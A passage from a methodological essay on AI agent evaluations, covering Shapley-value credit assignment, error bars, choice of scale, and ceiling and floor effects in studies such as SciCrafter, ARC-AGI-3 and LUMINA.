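By this calculation, the scientist contributes less than half of the gain attributed to it in the discovery gap, and the layout of its notes contributes the rest. Zhou and colleagues make the same comparison in their discussion, where they write that unstructured notes capture less than half of the achievable gain.

The correction can be made only for Gemini 3 Pro with the hint, because Zhou and colleagues tested the other formats only in that setting. The last two steps also can't be swapped, because an agent without a scientist has no notes to format. Testing the formats without the hint would show whether a good layout matters as much when the scientist works from poorer questions.

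### Averaging over the orders

If there is no reason to prefer one order, one can average each assistance's contribution over all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for a problem in game theory, in which several players earn something together and have to divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the idea with a queue. The players line up in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the earnings of those already there. A player's value is the average amount they receive.

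For an agent, the players are the assistances and the earnings are the success rate. With n assistances, the Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of assistances that doesn't contain A, and |S| is the number of assistances in the set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before A in the queue. With two assistances, A is equally likely to come first or second, so the formula reduces to

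φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)].

Applied to the three cases in the earlier table, it gives these values in percentage points:

| Model and setting | Hint | Scientist | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, curriculum | 27.75 | 10.25 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2, separate tasks | 24.0 | 17.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, separate tasks | 20.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain from all the assistances, which excludes the residual part of the shortfall. Audoly and colleagues list three other properties. The order of the inputs makes no difference, an input that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles each contribution. They state that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. So if someone has to divide the 41 points between GPT-5.2's hint and its scientist, 24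 and 17 is a defensible split.

It is less clear why anyone who wants to understand an agent should divide the points. The two-assistance formula is equivalent to the gain from adding A alone plus half the interaction. The hint and the scientist therefore each receive 5.5 of the 11 interaction points for GPT-5.2, and each lose 5.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. In an example from Audoly and colleagues, an input that has no effect unless another input is present still receives half of the joint effect. That split may be fair, but the half doesn't measure anything the input does by itself.

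The averages can also mislead a team deciding whether to add a scientist to an agent that already gets hints. With hints already in place, adding the scientist gained 22.5 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. The Shapley values of 17 and 8 understate the benefit for GPT-5.2 and overstate it for Qwen2.5-72B.

With only two assistances, the Shapley value adds no new information about which one matters more. The difference between the two values is always v(A) − v(B), because the other terms cancel. GPT-5.2's hint ranks above its scientist because the hint alone gave a success rate of 40.5% and the scientist alone gave 33.5%.

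Another difficulty is that an assistance's value depends on which other assistances the researchers chose to test. Shapley illustrates this with gloves. A left and a right glove together are worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right one, each glove has a value of 50 cents. If a third person joins with another right glove, the left glove's value rises to about 67 cents and each right glove's falls to about 17 cents. Similarly, if an agent needed both a scientist and a hint, adding a second, interchangeable hint to the study would raise the scientist's Shapley value, even though neither the scientist nor the agent had changed.

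Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the Shapley value for agents. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module runs on either a small default model, Llama3-8b-instruct, or the model under test. They measure the success rate for all 16 combinations and compute each module's Shapley value. The value measures the benefit of replacing the default model with the tested one in that module, so a low value may mean that the module matters little or that the tested model is hardly better at it than the default.

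Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to capture both individual contributions and interactions, but the four final values combine the two. The 16 success rates are more informative, and computing the Shapley values already requires them. A Shapley value can also be negative, as Liu found for a planning component, and then it can't be read as a share of a total.

### How much of the difference is chance

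All of this treats the published success rates as exact, although each comes from only 200 attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. The standard error of a success rate p from n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the errors of separate rates combine by adding their squares. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an effect gives the usual 95% range:

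| Effect | Size | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, Gemini 3 Pro in the curriculum | 26.5 | 4.7 | 17.3 to 35.7 |
| Scientist after the hint, same model and setting | 11.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 to 21.1 |
| Claim format instead of free-form notes, same model and setting | 6.0 | 4.9 | −3.5 to 15.5 |
| Interaction, GPT-5.2 on separate tasks | +11.0 | 6.6 | −1.9 to 23.9 |
| Interaction, Qwen2.5-72B on separate tasks | −11.0 | 6.2 | −23.1 to 1.1 |

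The hint clearly helps, and the scientist probably does too. The benefit of the claim format could easily be due to chance, so there is little support for the study's claim that the choice of format "critically affects" performance. The two large interactions are also compatible with zero, so the large effect of order on these two models may not be real.

The attempts aren't independent, which can make the errors both smaller and larger. Each configuration faced the same 25 tasks, some easy and some hard, so the rates should vary less between repetitions than 200 random draws would. Comparing configurations task by task, as both Jarmak and Miller advise, takes advantage of this. Zhou and colleagues publish the necessary figures for Gemini 3 Pro. Calculating its curriculum interaction for each task and then averaging reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 4.4, but the estimate of +2.5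 points still can't be distinguished from zero.

The curriculum probably has the opposite effect. An agent that misunderstands something at 8 lamps may repeat the mistake at 16 and 32, so its results within a family tend to be correlated. Five correlated attempts provide less information than five independent ones. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. The correction requires the results of each run, but the published tables give only the number of successes per task.

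*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating such errors, warns that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

SciCrafter contains a test of this. The curriculum starts each family with 4 lamps, when the agent has no easier circuit to learn from. Unless agents carried lessons from one family to another, Gemini 3 Pro's 4-lamp results inside and outside the curriculum come from the same experiment run twice. But it succeeded unaided in 23 of 40 attempts in the curriculum and 15 of 40 outside it. With both assistances, it succeeded in 37 and 29. The interaction at this level was +10 points in one setting and −35 in the other. These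 results include the simultaneous task, which had looked like a perfect example of overlap. In the curriculum, its four success counts were 6, 6, 5 and 7 out of 8, which show no overlap.

Picking out the largest effects makes matters worse. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses this for researchers who compare every model with every other, since the more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one will look impressive by luck. The +11 and −11 are the extremes of 16 interactions:

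| Model | Interaction in the curriculum | Interaction on separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | +11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Grok 4 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.0 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.5 | +3.5 |

If the true interaction were zero in all 16 cases and the attempts were independent, the largest measured interaction would typically be around 13 points, positive or negative. All the measured interactions are smaller than that. Their root mean square is 5.0 points, compared with the 6.4 that chance alone would produce. The table therefore gives no reason to believe that these models differ in how the hint and the scientist combine.

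The averages over the eight models are much steadier. In the curriculum, the scientist adds 10.6 points without the hint and 11.4 with it. On separate tasks, it adds 12.7 and 12.9. The hint adds between 23 and 24 points in either order and either setting. The mean of the 16 interactions is +0.5, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the attempts are independent. The study therefore supports the general claim that the hint is worth about twice as much as the scientist, whichever comes first. It has too little data to establish the differences between individual models that a claim about a shifting bottleneck depends on.

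Even a mean interaction of zero doesn't prove that the two kinds of help act separately. Overlap in some circuits could cancel dependence in others, and the interaction would be different on another scale, such as the logarithm of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points in a single model, a team would need about 2,700 independent attempts per configuration, over 13 times as many as Zhou and colleagues made. Repeating the same 25 tasks to reach that number wouldn't show whether the result holds for other circuits. As Miller points out, repetition reduces the noise in a model's answers to the chosen questions but not the noise from the choice of questions.

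## How ratios, ceilings and floors change the reading of the Minecraft results

Agents that improve from 10% to 20% and from 80% to 90% both gain 10 percentage points, but the first doubles its successes and the second halves its failures, so which gained more depends on the scale. Zhou and colleagues report their gaps both in points and as ratios to the baseline, and the models that need hints most differ between the two scales.

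### The same hints on four scales

Let p be the success rate without the hint and q the rate with it. The gain can be expressed in at least four ways:

- *Points*: q − p, the extra successes per 100 attempts.
- *Gap ratio*: (q − p) / p, the extra successes as a multiple of the successes the agent already had. A ratio of 1 means that the success rate doubled.
- *Share of the shortfall closed*: (q − p) / (1 − p), the proportion of failures that became successes.
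- *Log-odds gain*: ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)].

The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so a rate of 75% has odds of 3. The odds triple each time the rate rises from 10% to 25%, from 25% to 50%, from 50% to 75% or from 75% to 90%. Each of these steps is a log-odds gain of 1.10, although they range from 15 to 25 percentage points.

Here are the hint gains from the curriculum on all four scales, calculated from the published success rates:

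| Model | Baseline | With hint | Points | Gap ratio | Share of shortfall closed | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 26.5 | 1.02 | 36% | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 1.00 | 34% | 1.11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 0.98 | 29% | 1.03 |
| Grok 4 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 0.89 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 1.19 | 32% | 1.16 |
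| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 | 1.30 | 29% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 1.07 | 17% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 37.5 | 27.0 | 2.57 | 30% | 1.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro's gain ranks first by share of the shortfall, second in points, fourth in log-odds and fifth by gap ratio. Qwen3-32B's gain ranks first on every scale except share of the shortfall, where it ranks fourth. Qwen2.5-72B's gain ranks last on three scales, but by gap ratio it ranks ahead of those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

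Each scale fits a different assumption about how help works. If a task has several stages whose success probabilities multiply, a hint that improves one stage multiplies the overall success rate by the same factor whatever the agent's other weaknesses, so the gap ratio stays constant. If the hint gives the agent a second, independent way to succeed, it closes the same share of any shortfall. If it acts like a fixed amount of extra skill, the usual statistical models predict a constant log-odds gain. The study provides no evidence about which assumption applies to redstone circuits.

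### Why a low baseline inflates a ratio

Zhou and colleagues introduce the gap ratio to compare models with different baselines. In their example, a gap of 4 points gives a ratio of 0.15 for Gemini 3 Pro and a "much more substantial" 0.38 for Qwen3-32B. For both models, 4 points means 8 more working circuits in 200 attempts. The ratios differ only because Qwen3-32B had a lower baseline.

Adding the scientist to the hint raised the success rates of both Grok 4 and Qwen2.5-72B by exactly 14.0 points, but their gap ratios are 0.62 and 1.00 because their baselines are 22.5% and 14.0%. The study claims that the scientist and its notebook bring relative gains of 0.33 to 1.00, and Qwen2.5-72B's ratio is the top of that range. The study calculates these gains by dividing by the baseline, which is the wrong starting point because the agents already had the hint when the scientist was added. Dividing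 by the success rate with the hint gives a range of 0.16 to 0.48.

A low baseline also makes the ratio sensitive to luck. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 21 of its 200 unaided attempts. With four more successes, its gap ratio would have been 2.0 instead of 2.57, and with four fewer it would have been 3.4. The same changes would have a smaller effect on Gemini 3 Pro, giving it a ratio of 0.88 or 1.19. When Gemini 3 Pro attempted the 32-lamp circuits without the curriculum, it succeeded once in 40 attempts unaided and ten times with hints, for a gap ratio of 9. If that one unaided attempt had failed, the ratio would have been undefined because the baseline would have been zero.

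The study's main table includes a warning that ceiling and floor effects can affect ratios. They can also affect gains measured in points, because no model can gain more points than its shortfall.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The choice of scale can even decide whether two kinds of help reinforce each other or overlap. When Qwen3-32B faced every task afresh, it succeeded in 11.0% of attempts unaided, 30.5% with the hint, 18.5% with the scientist and 41.5% with both. The scientist's gain was therefore:

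| Scale | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Ratio to the starting rate | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Share of the shortfall closed | 8% | 16% |
| Log-odds | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The hint seems to make the scientist more useful when the interaction is measured in points (+3.5), but less useful when it is measured in log-odds (−0.13).

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus used an example from memory research to explain why this happens in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). People recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition and falls with time in both, but it falls by more in the second. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, while the theory concerns the quality of the stored information. Researchers usually know only that better information makes a correct answer more likely, so the larger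 fall doesn't establish that people forget faster in the second condition, although researchers would usually conclude that it does.

Loftus drew four curves that could link quality to probability and applied each to the same data. With a straight line or one kind of curve, forgetting is faster in the second condition. With a steeper curve the rates are equal, and with another curve forgetting is slower in the second condition. He concluded that researchers who know only that the curve rises can interpret an interaction only if it crosses over, meaning that one factor reverses the order of the results for the other. A lack of interaction has the same problem when both factors have an effect, because effects that add up in probability may not add up in quality.

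None of SciCrafter's 16 interactions crosses over, because in every combination of model and setting, each kind of help raised the average success rate both with and without the other. Rescaling the success rates can therefore remove any one of these interactions. For Qwen3-32B, replacing the four rates with their ranks, from 0 to 3, is enough. Adding the scientist then raises the rank from 0 to 1 without the hint and from 2 to 3 with it, a gain of 1 in both cases.

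Measuring in log-odds weakens the finding that the hint and the scientist don't interact on average. Eight of the 16 interactions are negative in points, but 11 are negative in log-odds, where the mean is −0.20, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the attempts are independent. This happens because the scientist adds about 12 points with or without the hint, but the average starting rate is 17% without the hint and 41% with it. Below 50%, the same gain in points is a smaller change in log-odds when the starting rate is higher. Leaving out the 64-lamp circuits, which no model completed, halves the mean to −0.10, which is compatible with zero. Whether the two kinds of help overlap therefore depends on both the scale and the choice of tasks.

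Gemini 3 Pro's results on 4-lamp circuits outside the curriculum show a crossover. The scientist raised the success rate from 37.5% to 70.0% without the hint, but lowered it from 75.0% to 72.5% with it. If that interaction were real, no rescaling that preserves the order of the success rates could remove it. However, the 2.5-point drop is one attempt out of 40, and Loftus noted that a sample can show a crossover when the population has none.

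More than three decades after Loftus, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues called crossover interactions "nonremovable" and warned that psychologists only seem to understand what an interaction is. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extended the argument in *Buy three but get only two*. An experiment with two factors has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and they argue that the smallest is always uninterpretable. In SciCrafter, the interaction is the smallest effect for every model in both settings. The problem is especially relevant to agents because, as Rohrer and Arslan note in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, it arises with success-or-failure outcomes and with scales that have floors and ceilings.

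Loftus assumed that a probability is interesting only for what it reveals about something else. But a company that wants working circuits cares about the success rate itself, so an interaction of 11 points, if it is real, means 11 more circuits per 100 attempts. Loftus's argument applies when someone reads the points as amounts of a capacity.

Some findings hold on any scale that rises with the success rate. Hints raise every model's success rate, and the hint alone gives a higher rate than the scientist alone in 15 of the 16 combinations. But the claim that one model has a larger identification gap than another depends on the scale, because it compares differences with different starting points. The same is true of the claim that the application gap is larger than the identification gap. The application gap can't be computed in log-odds, because a success rate of 100% has infinite odds.

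### The circuits that no agent could build

Gemini 3 Pro's results in the curriculum show where there was room to improve:

| Lamps | Baseline | With hint | With hint and scientist | Hint's gain in points | Gap ratio | Share of shortfall closed | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 25.0 | 0.43 | 59% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 1.23 | 59% | 1.70 |
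| 16 | 27.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 1.45 | 55% | 1.70 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 2.20 | 31% | 1.54 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | undefined | 0% | undefined |

Whether hints matter more for easy or hard circuits depends on the scale. Hints matter most for the hardest circuits that the agent could build at all when measured by gap ratio, but least for those same circuits when measured by share of the shortfall. In points and log-odds, they matter most for circuits of medium difficulty.

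At 4 lamps, the scientist could add at most 17.5 points after the hint, and it added 10. In the pulse task, the agent succeeded in all 8 attempts with the hint alone, so the scientist couldn't improve the result. But a small gain on an easy task isn't always a ceiling effect. At 4 lamps without the hint, the scientist could have added up to 42.5 points and added nothing.

The 64-lamp circuits are the opposite case, and they strongly affect the study's main conclusion. Their whole shortfall of 100 points counts towards the application gap. Because they make up a fifth of the tasks, they contribute 20 of the 36 points in Gemini 3 Pro's application gap. Without them, the application gap is 20.0 points and the identification gap is 33.1, so the identification gap becomes the larger of the two.

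Since no model completed a 64-lamp circuit even with full help, the same correction is possible for the others, on the assumption that they also failed with less help:

| Model | Identification gap, all circuits | Application gap, all circuits | Identification gap, up to 32 lamps | Application gap, up to 32 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 40.0 | 31.9 | 25.0 |
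| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 31.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0 | 44.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.0 | 43.5 | 25.0 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.5 | 47.0 | 28.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.0 | 53.5 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.0 | 57.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

With up to 32 lamps, identification is the largest gap for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and application is the largest for the other five models. The abstract of an earlier version of the study made a similar claim about frontier models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the identification gap exceeds the next largest by only about one standard error, so the difference may be due to chance.

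The 64-lamp circuits should arguably be kept, because they are part of the benchmark, the agents failed them, and leaving out the hardest tasks makes any agent look better. But the application gap is only a residual, so it can't show whether the agents didn't know where repeaters belong, couldn't plan a layout that large, or needed more than 50 trials.

The designers also choose how many such tasks to include. If Zhou and colleagues had added a 128-lamp level that every agent failed, Gemini 3 Pro's application gap would have risen to 46.7 points and its identification gap would have fallen to 22.1, even though the agent itself had not changed.

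### Whether the bottleneck is shifting

Zhou and colleagues claim that the bottleneck shifts from application towards identification in stronger models. It could seem to shift either because stronger models gain more from hints or because they have less shortfall left once they have all the help.

In the curriculum, the three strongest models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) gained an average of 25.7 points from hints, compared with 21.7 for the other five. Their average application gap was 39.0 points, compared with 49.1. The application gap therefore exceeded the hint gain by 13.3 points for the three strongest models and by 27.4 for the others, a difference of about 14 points. About ten of those points come from the smaller application gap and four from the larger hint gain. When the models faced every task afresh, the smaller application gap contributed 12 points and the larger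 hint gain contributed 1.

Even the four-point difference disappears when the gains are measured in log-odds. In the curriculum, hints produce an average gain of 1.14 for both the three strongest models and the other five. On separate tasks, the strongest models gain less, 1.23 compared with 1.39. So there is no good evidence that identifying what to investigate is a bigger problem for stronger models. Identification is a larger part of their shortfall mainly because the rest is smaller, which Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge when they describe identification as "comparatively dominating".

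General improvement would produce this pattern with almost any kind of help. Suppose a hint always multiplies the odds of success by 3.15, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, while models get better for unrelated reasons:

| Baseline | With hint | Hint's gain | Shortfall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 16 | 74 |
| 26 | 52.5 | 26.5 | 47.5 |
| 50 | 76 | 26 | 24 |
| 80 | 93 | 13 | 7 |

The remaining shortfall is more than four times the gain from the hint at a baseline of 10%, but about half the gain at 80%. The bottleneck would seem to have shifted to identification, although the hint's underlying effect was the same at every baseline. The gain in points also rises and then falls as the baseline increases, so a team could report first that models were getting worse at asking questions and later that they were getting better.

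The word "shifting" also implies a change over time. SciCrafter compares eight models of different sizes from different developers, so a difference between a strong and a weak model is only indirect evidence of how successive models change.

### How quickly a floor can become a ceiling

A benchmark may lose its room for measurement within a few months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports scores between 0.1% and 0.5% for four frontier models at the benchmark's release in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

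Each level's score is the ratio of a typical human's number of actions to the agent's, squared, so it is not a success rate. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio is a choice of scale, and it affects the size of the gains. Halving an agent's actions from four times the human number to twice the human number adds 19 points, and halving them again adds 75. Without the squaring, the gains would be 25 and 50 points.

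An agent that scores at the floor on two tasks may be much closer to solving one than the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided in two of the games. With a scaffold that researchers had designed around other games in the public set, it scored 97.1% in one and still 0.0% in the other. A floor score on SciCrafter's 64-lamp circuits could likewise mean that an agent lacks a single fact or that it is very far from a solution.

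The gains from one kind of help also look different as the baseline rises. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points, when the company let the model keep its private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. A later setup for GPT-6 Astra made similar changes. On a different, harder set of games, it raised the score at the maximum reasoning effort from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 36 points, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second improvement looks larger in points but much smaller as a ratio, because the first nearly tripled the score and the second raised it by little more than half.

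Differences shrink as scores approach the ceiling. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. The extra effort therefore added about 45 points in the first setup and less than 1 in the second. The model may no longer have needed the extra effort once it could remember its earlier thinking, or the games may have become too easy to show a benefit, and we can't tell which from these scores.

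Two agents that both score close to 100% can still differ in how many actions they need, because the score limits the credit for beating the human baseline. ARC Prize found that, at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline on average. This difference barely affects its score.

### Choosing tasks and scales that leave room

One remedy is to calibrate the difficulty. ARC Prize tested each game on ten people and included it only if at least two of them completed every level. This shows that the tasks are possible, which matters when an agent fails all of them, but the first models still scored at the floor. Measuring the effect of an assistance requires tasks that suit the agents. This is easy in SciCrafter, where users can set any number of lamps. With full help, Gemini 3 Pro completed 55% of the 32-lamp circuits and none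 of the 64-lamp ones, so circuits with 40 or 50 lamps would probably reveal much more about its limits. Researchers can also choose a different difficulty for each agent so that all the baselines are equal, although the agents then face different tasks.

Another remedy is to report each level separately. *ARC-AGI-3* argues for scoring by level because a single total for each game would hide where an agent is weak. Zhou and colleagues published useful tables of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro and could do the same for the other seven models. Per-level results also help readers catch mistakes in the summary. For example, Zhou and colleagues write that the unaided agent fails completely at 32 lamps, but their tables show 5 successes in 40 attempts in the curriculum and 1 in 40 outside it.

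Even when results are reported by level, the overall gap depends on how the levels are weighted. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Gemini 3 Pro's application gap in SciCrafter would be 50.7 points with those weights, compared with 36.0 with equal weights and 20.0 with the 64-lamp circuits left out. A team that wants to compare an application gap with anything else should choose the weights before it sees the results.

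Reporting several scales side by side takes little extra work. If a conclusion holds on all of them, as the benefit of hints does, readers needn't worry about the choice of scale. If it holds on only one, researchers should explain why that scale suits the question. Otherwise, they could pick whichever of the four scales gives the headline they want. Publishing the raw counts matters most, because readers can calculate any scale from them.

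When tasks can grow without limit, performance can instead be measured by the size of circuit that an agent completes half the time. This scale has no upper end, so it leaves no residual to label as an application gap. Interpolating between Gemini 3 Pro's results at the curriculum's levels gives about 5 lamps unaided, 8 with the scientist, 25 with the hint and 34 with both. These estimates are rough because each level had 40 attempts and there is a wide gap between the 32- and 64-lamp levels. Difficulty also rises in jumps, so adding 10 lamps may be trivial at one size and hard at another.

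## Perfect planning, state tracking and shortened history in simulated tasks

The hints in the Minecraft study were short phrases that Zhou and colleagues chose in advance, and some revealed more than others. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate the help instead. They built three simple worlds in which the program can always access the true state of the task and compute the best next move. They then gave agents perfect planning, perfect state tracking or a shortened history, and measured how the success rate changed.

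### Three worlds with exact oracles

Exact help is hard to provide for ordinary work. A programming job usually has many good solutions, so someone would have to list every acceptable next step from every situation the agent might reach. In a generated world, a program can find the optimal moves from wherever the agent is, even after a mistake. It can also produce any number of new tasks, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The prompt states all the rules and each move is one simple command, so agents should rarely fail because they lack a fact or can't write a valid command.

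- *ListWorld*: the agent turns a list into a shorter target list by removing elements one at a time. It has to work from left to right and can't go back to earlier elements.
- *TreeWorld*: the agent looks for a particular value in a branching tree. It sees the branches below a point only when it asks for them, so it has to remember which ones it hasn't explored.
- *GridWorld*: the agent moves up, down, left or right across a square grid to reach a goal within a limited number of moves. Stepping into a hole costs three extra moves.

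Before each move, the planning oracle describes a subtask that the agent can finish in one move without thinking ahead, and that move is always optimal. The state oracle gives a short, accurate description of the current situation, such as the agent's position on the grid. The history-pruning oracle deletes the record of earlier moves, replies and reasoning, and leaves a compact description of the task's current state.

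The planning and state oracles use only the task description and the agent's past moves and observations, so a perfect reasoner could have produced the same information. They therefore test a skill more cleanly than the Minecraft hints, which pointed to rules the agent hadn't yet discovered. But the two oracles overlap, because the planning oracle needs the true state to find a good move and so also does some of the agent's state tracking. In TreeWorld, for example, an agent that is told which branch to open next has less need to remember the others.

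### A short ListWorld episode

Suppose the agent has to turn the list [4, 7, 2, 9, 5] into [4, 2, 5] by removing the 7 and the 9. Positions count from 0, so the 7 is at position 1 and the 9 is at position 3.

1. The agent removes position 1. The list is now [4, 2, 9, 5], and the 9 has shifted to position 2.
2. The agent removes position 2, which leaves [4, 2, 5].
3. The agent declares the task done.

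After each move the game gives only a minimal reply, such as a confirmation that the move succeeded. An agent that forgets the shift will remove position 3 in the second step, which deletes the 5 and leaves [4, 2, 9]. The agent can't put the 5 back, and it can't remove the 9 either because it has to work from left to right, so this one mistake makes it fail the episode.

The table shows what the agent has to work with before its second move. The wording of the planning hint is invented.

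| Oracles | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| None | The original task, its own reasoning and first move, and the game's reply |
| State | All of that, plus "the list is now [4, 2, 9, 5]" |
| Planning | All of that except the current list, plus "remove the 9" |
| State and planning | The full history, the current list and "remove the 9" |
| State and pruning | Only the task of turning [4, 2, 9, 5] into [4, 2, 5] |
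| All three | The same shortened task, plus "remove the 9" |

The wording of a planning hint can matter a great deal. "Remove position 2" would give the agent the whole answer, whereas "remove the 9" still leaves it to work out where the 9 is, which is the hard part. Pruning the history changes the task more deeply, because it turns one long episode into a series of fresh, short ones.

### Why there are six configurations

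The study leaves out two of the eight possible combinations, pruning alone and pruning with planning, because pruning needs the state oracle. An agent with neither a history nor a description of the current state would see the original list and could not tell what it had already removed.

With S for the state oracle, P for planning and H for history pruning, the study can measure the gain from pruning as v(SH) − v(S) or as v(SPH) − v(SP). It can't measure v(H) − v(none), so it can't show how a shorter history would affect an agent that tracks the state itself. The usual Shapley value can't be computed either, because it requires all eight configurations. Averaging over only the three orders in which the state oracle comes before pruning would be a different rule for dividing the credit.

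GridWorld could have been an exception. According to its prompt, the agent receives its new position and remaining moves after every move. An agent that kept only the latest reply would still know where it was, so milder pruning could have filled in the missing configurations there.

Rakhsha and colleagues summarise each oracle's effect by averaging it over the settings of the others. Three comparisons are possible for planning (with no other oracle, with the state oracle, and with the state oracle and pruning) and two for each of the other oracles. The average effect may not match the gain in any configuration. If state tracking added 40 points without planning and nothing with it, for example, the average would be 20 points. The summary would also omit the overlap between the two oracles, which could be calculated from the study's results.

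### How small errors build up over many steps

In ListWorld the agent has to get every step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps |
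|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% |

An agent can therefore be right at most steps and still fail nearly every task. Rakhsha and colleagues found that in some settings, agents chose an optimal move more than 60% of the time but almost never completed the task.

The same arithmetic makes the effects of assistances depend on each other. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, and two assistances each halve its errors per step. Whichever is added first raises the success rate from 0.5% to 8%, a gain of about 7 points, and the second raises it to 28%, a gain of about 20 points. The interaction is about +13 points, even though each assistance halves the errors per step with or without the other.

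Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 connected jobs that involved calls to online services. Based on the models' results on the separate jobs, the formula predicted a 41.4% success rate on the 20-job chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which doesn't check every earlier job in a chain. The rest probably comes from errors clustering in some tasks. For example, an agent that is perfect on half its tasks and 90% accurate per step on the other half has an average accuracy of 95% per step. The formula would predict that it completes 8% of its 50-step tasks, but it would complete about 50%.

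One also cannot infer from success rates at different task lengths how errors arise. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same success rates can come from agents whose risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

The assumption that agents never correct a mistake is also too strong, but agents miss many chances to recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

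### Setting every model to the same baseline

Larger models did better in all three worlds and so had less room to improve. To compare the oracles fairly across model sizes, Rakhsha and colleagues chose the difficulty separately for each size. In ListWorld and TreeWorld, they picked tasks on which the model succeeded about 30% of the time, which meant longer tasks for larger models. In GridWorld, the larger models' success rates never fell that low, so they picked tasks with a success rate of about 75% for every size.

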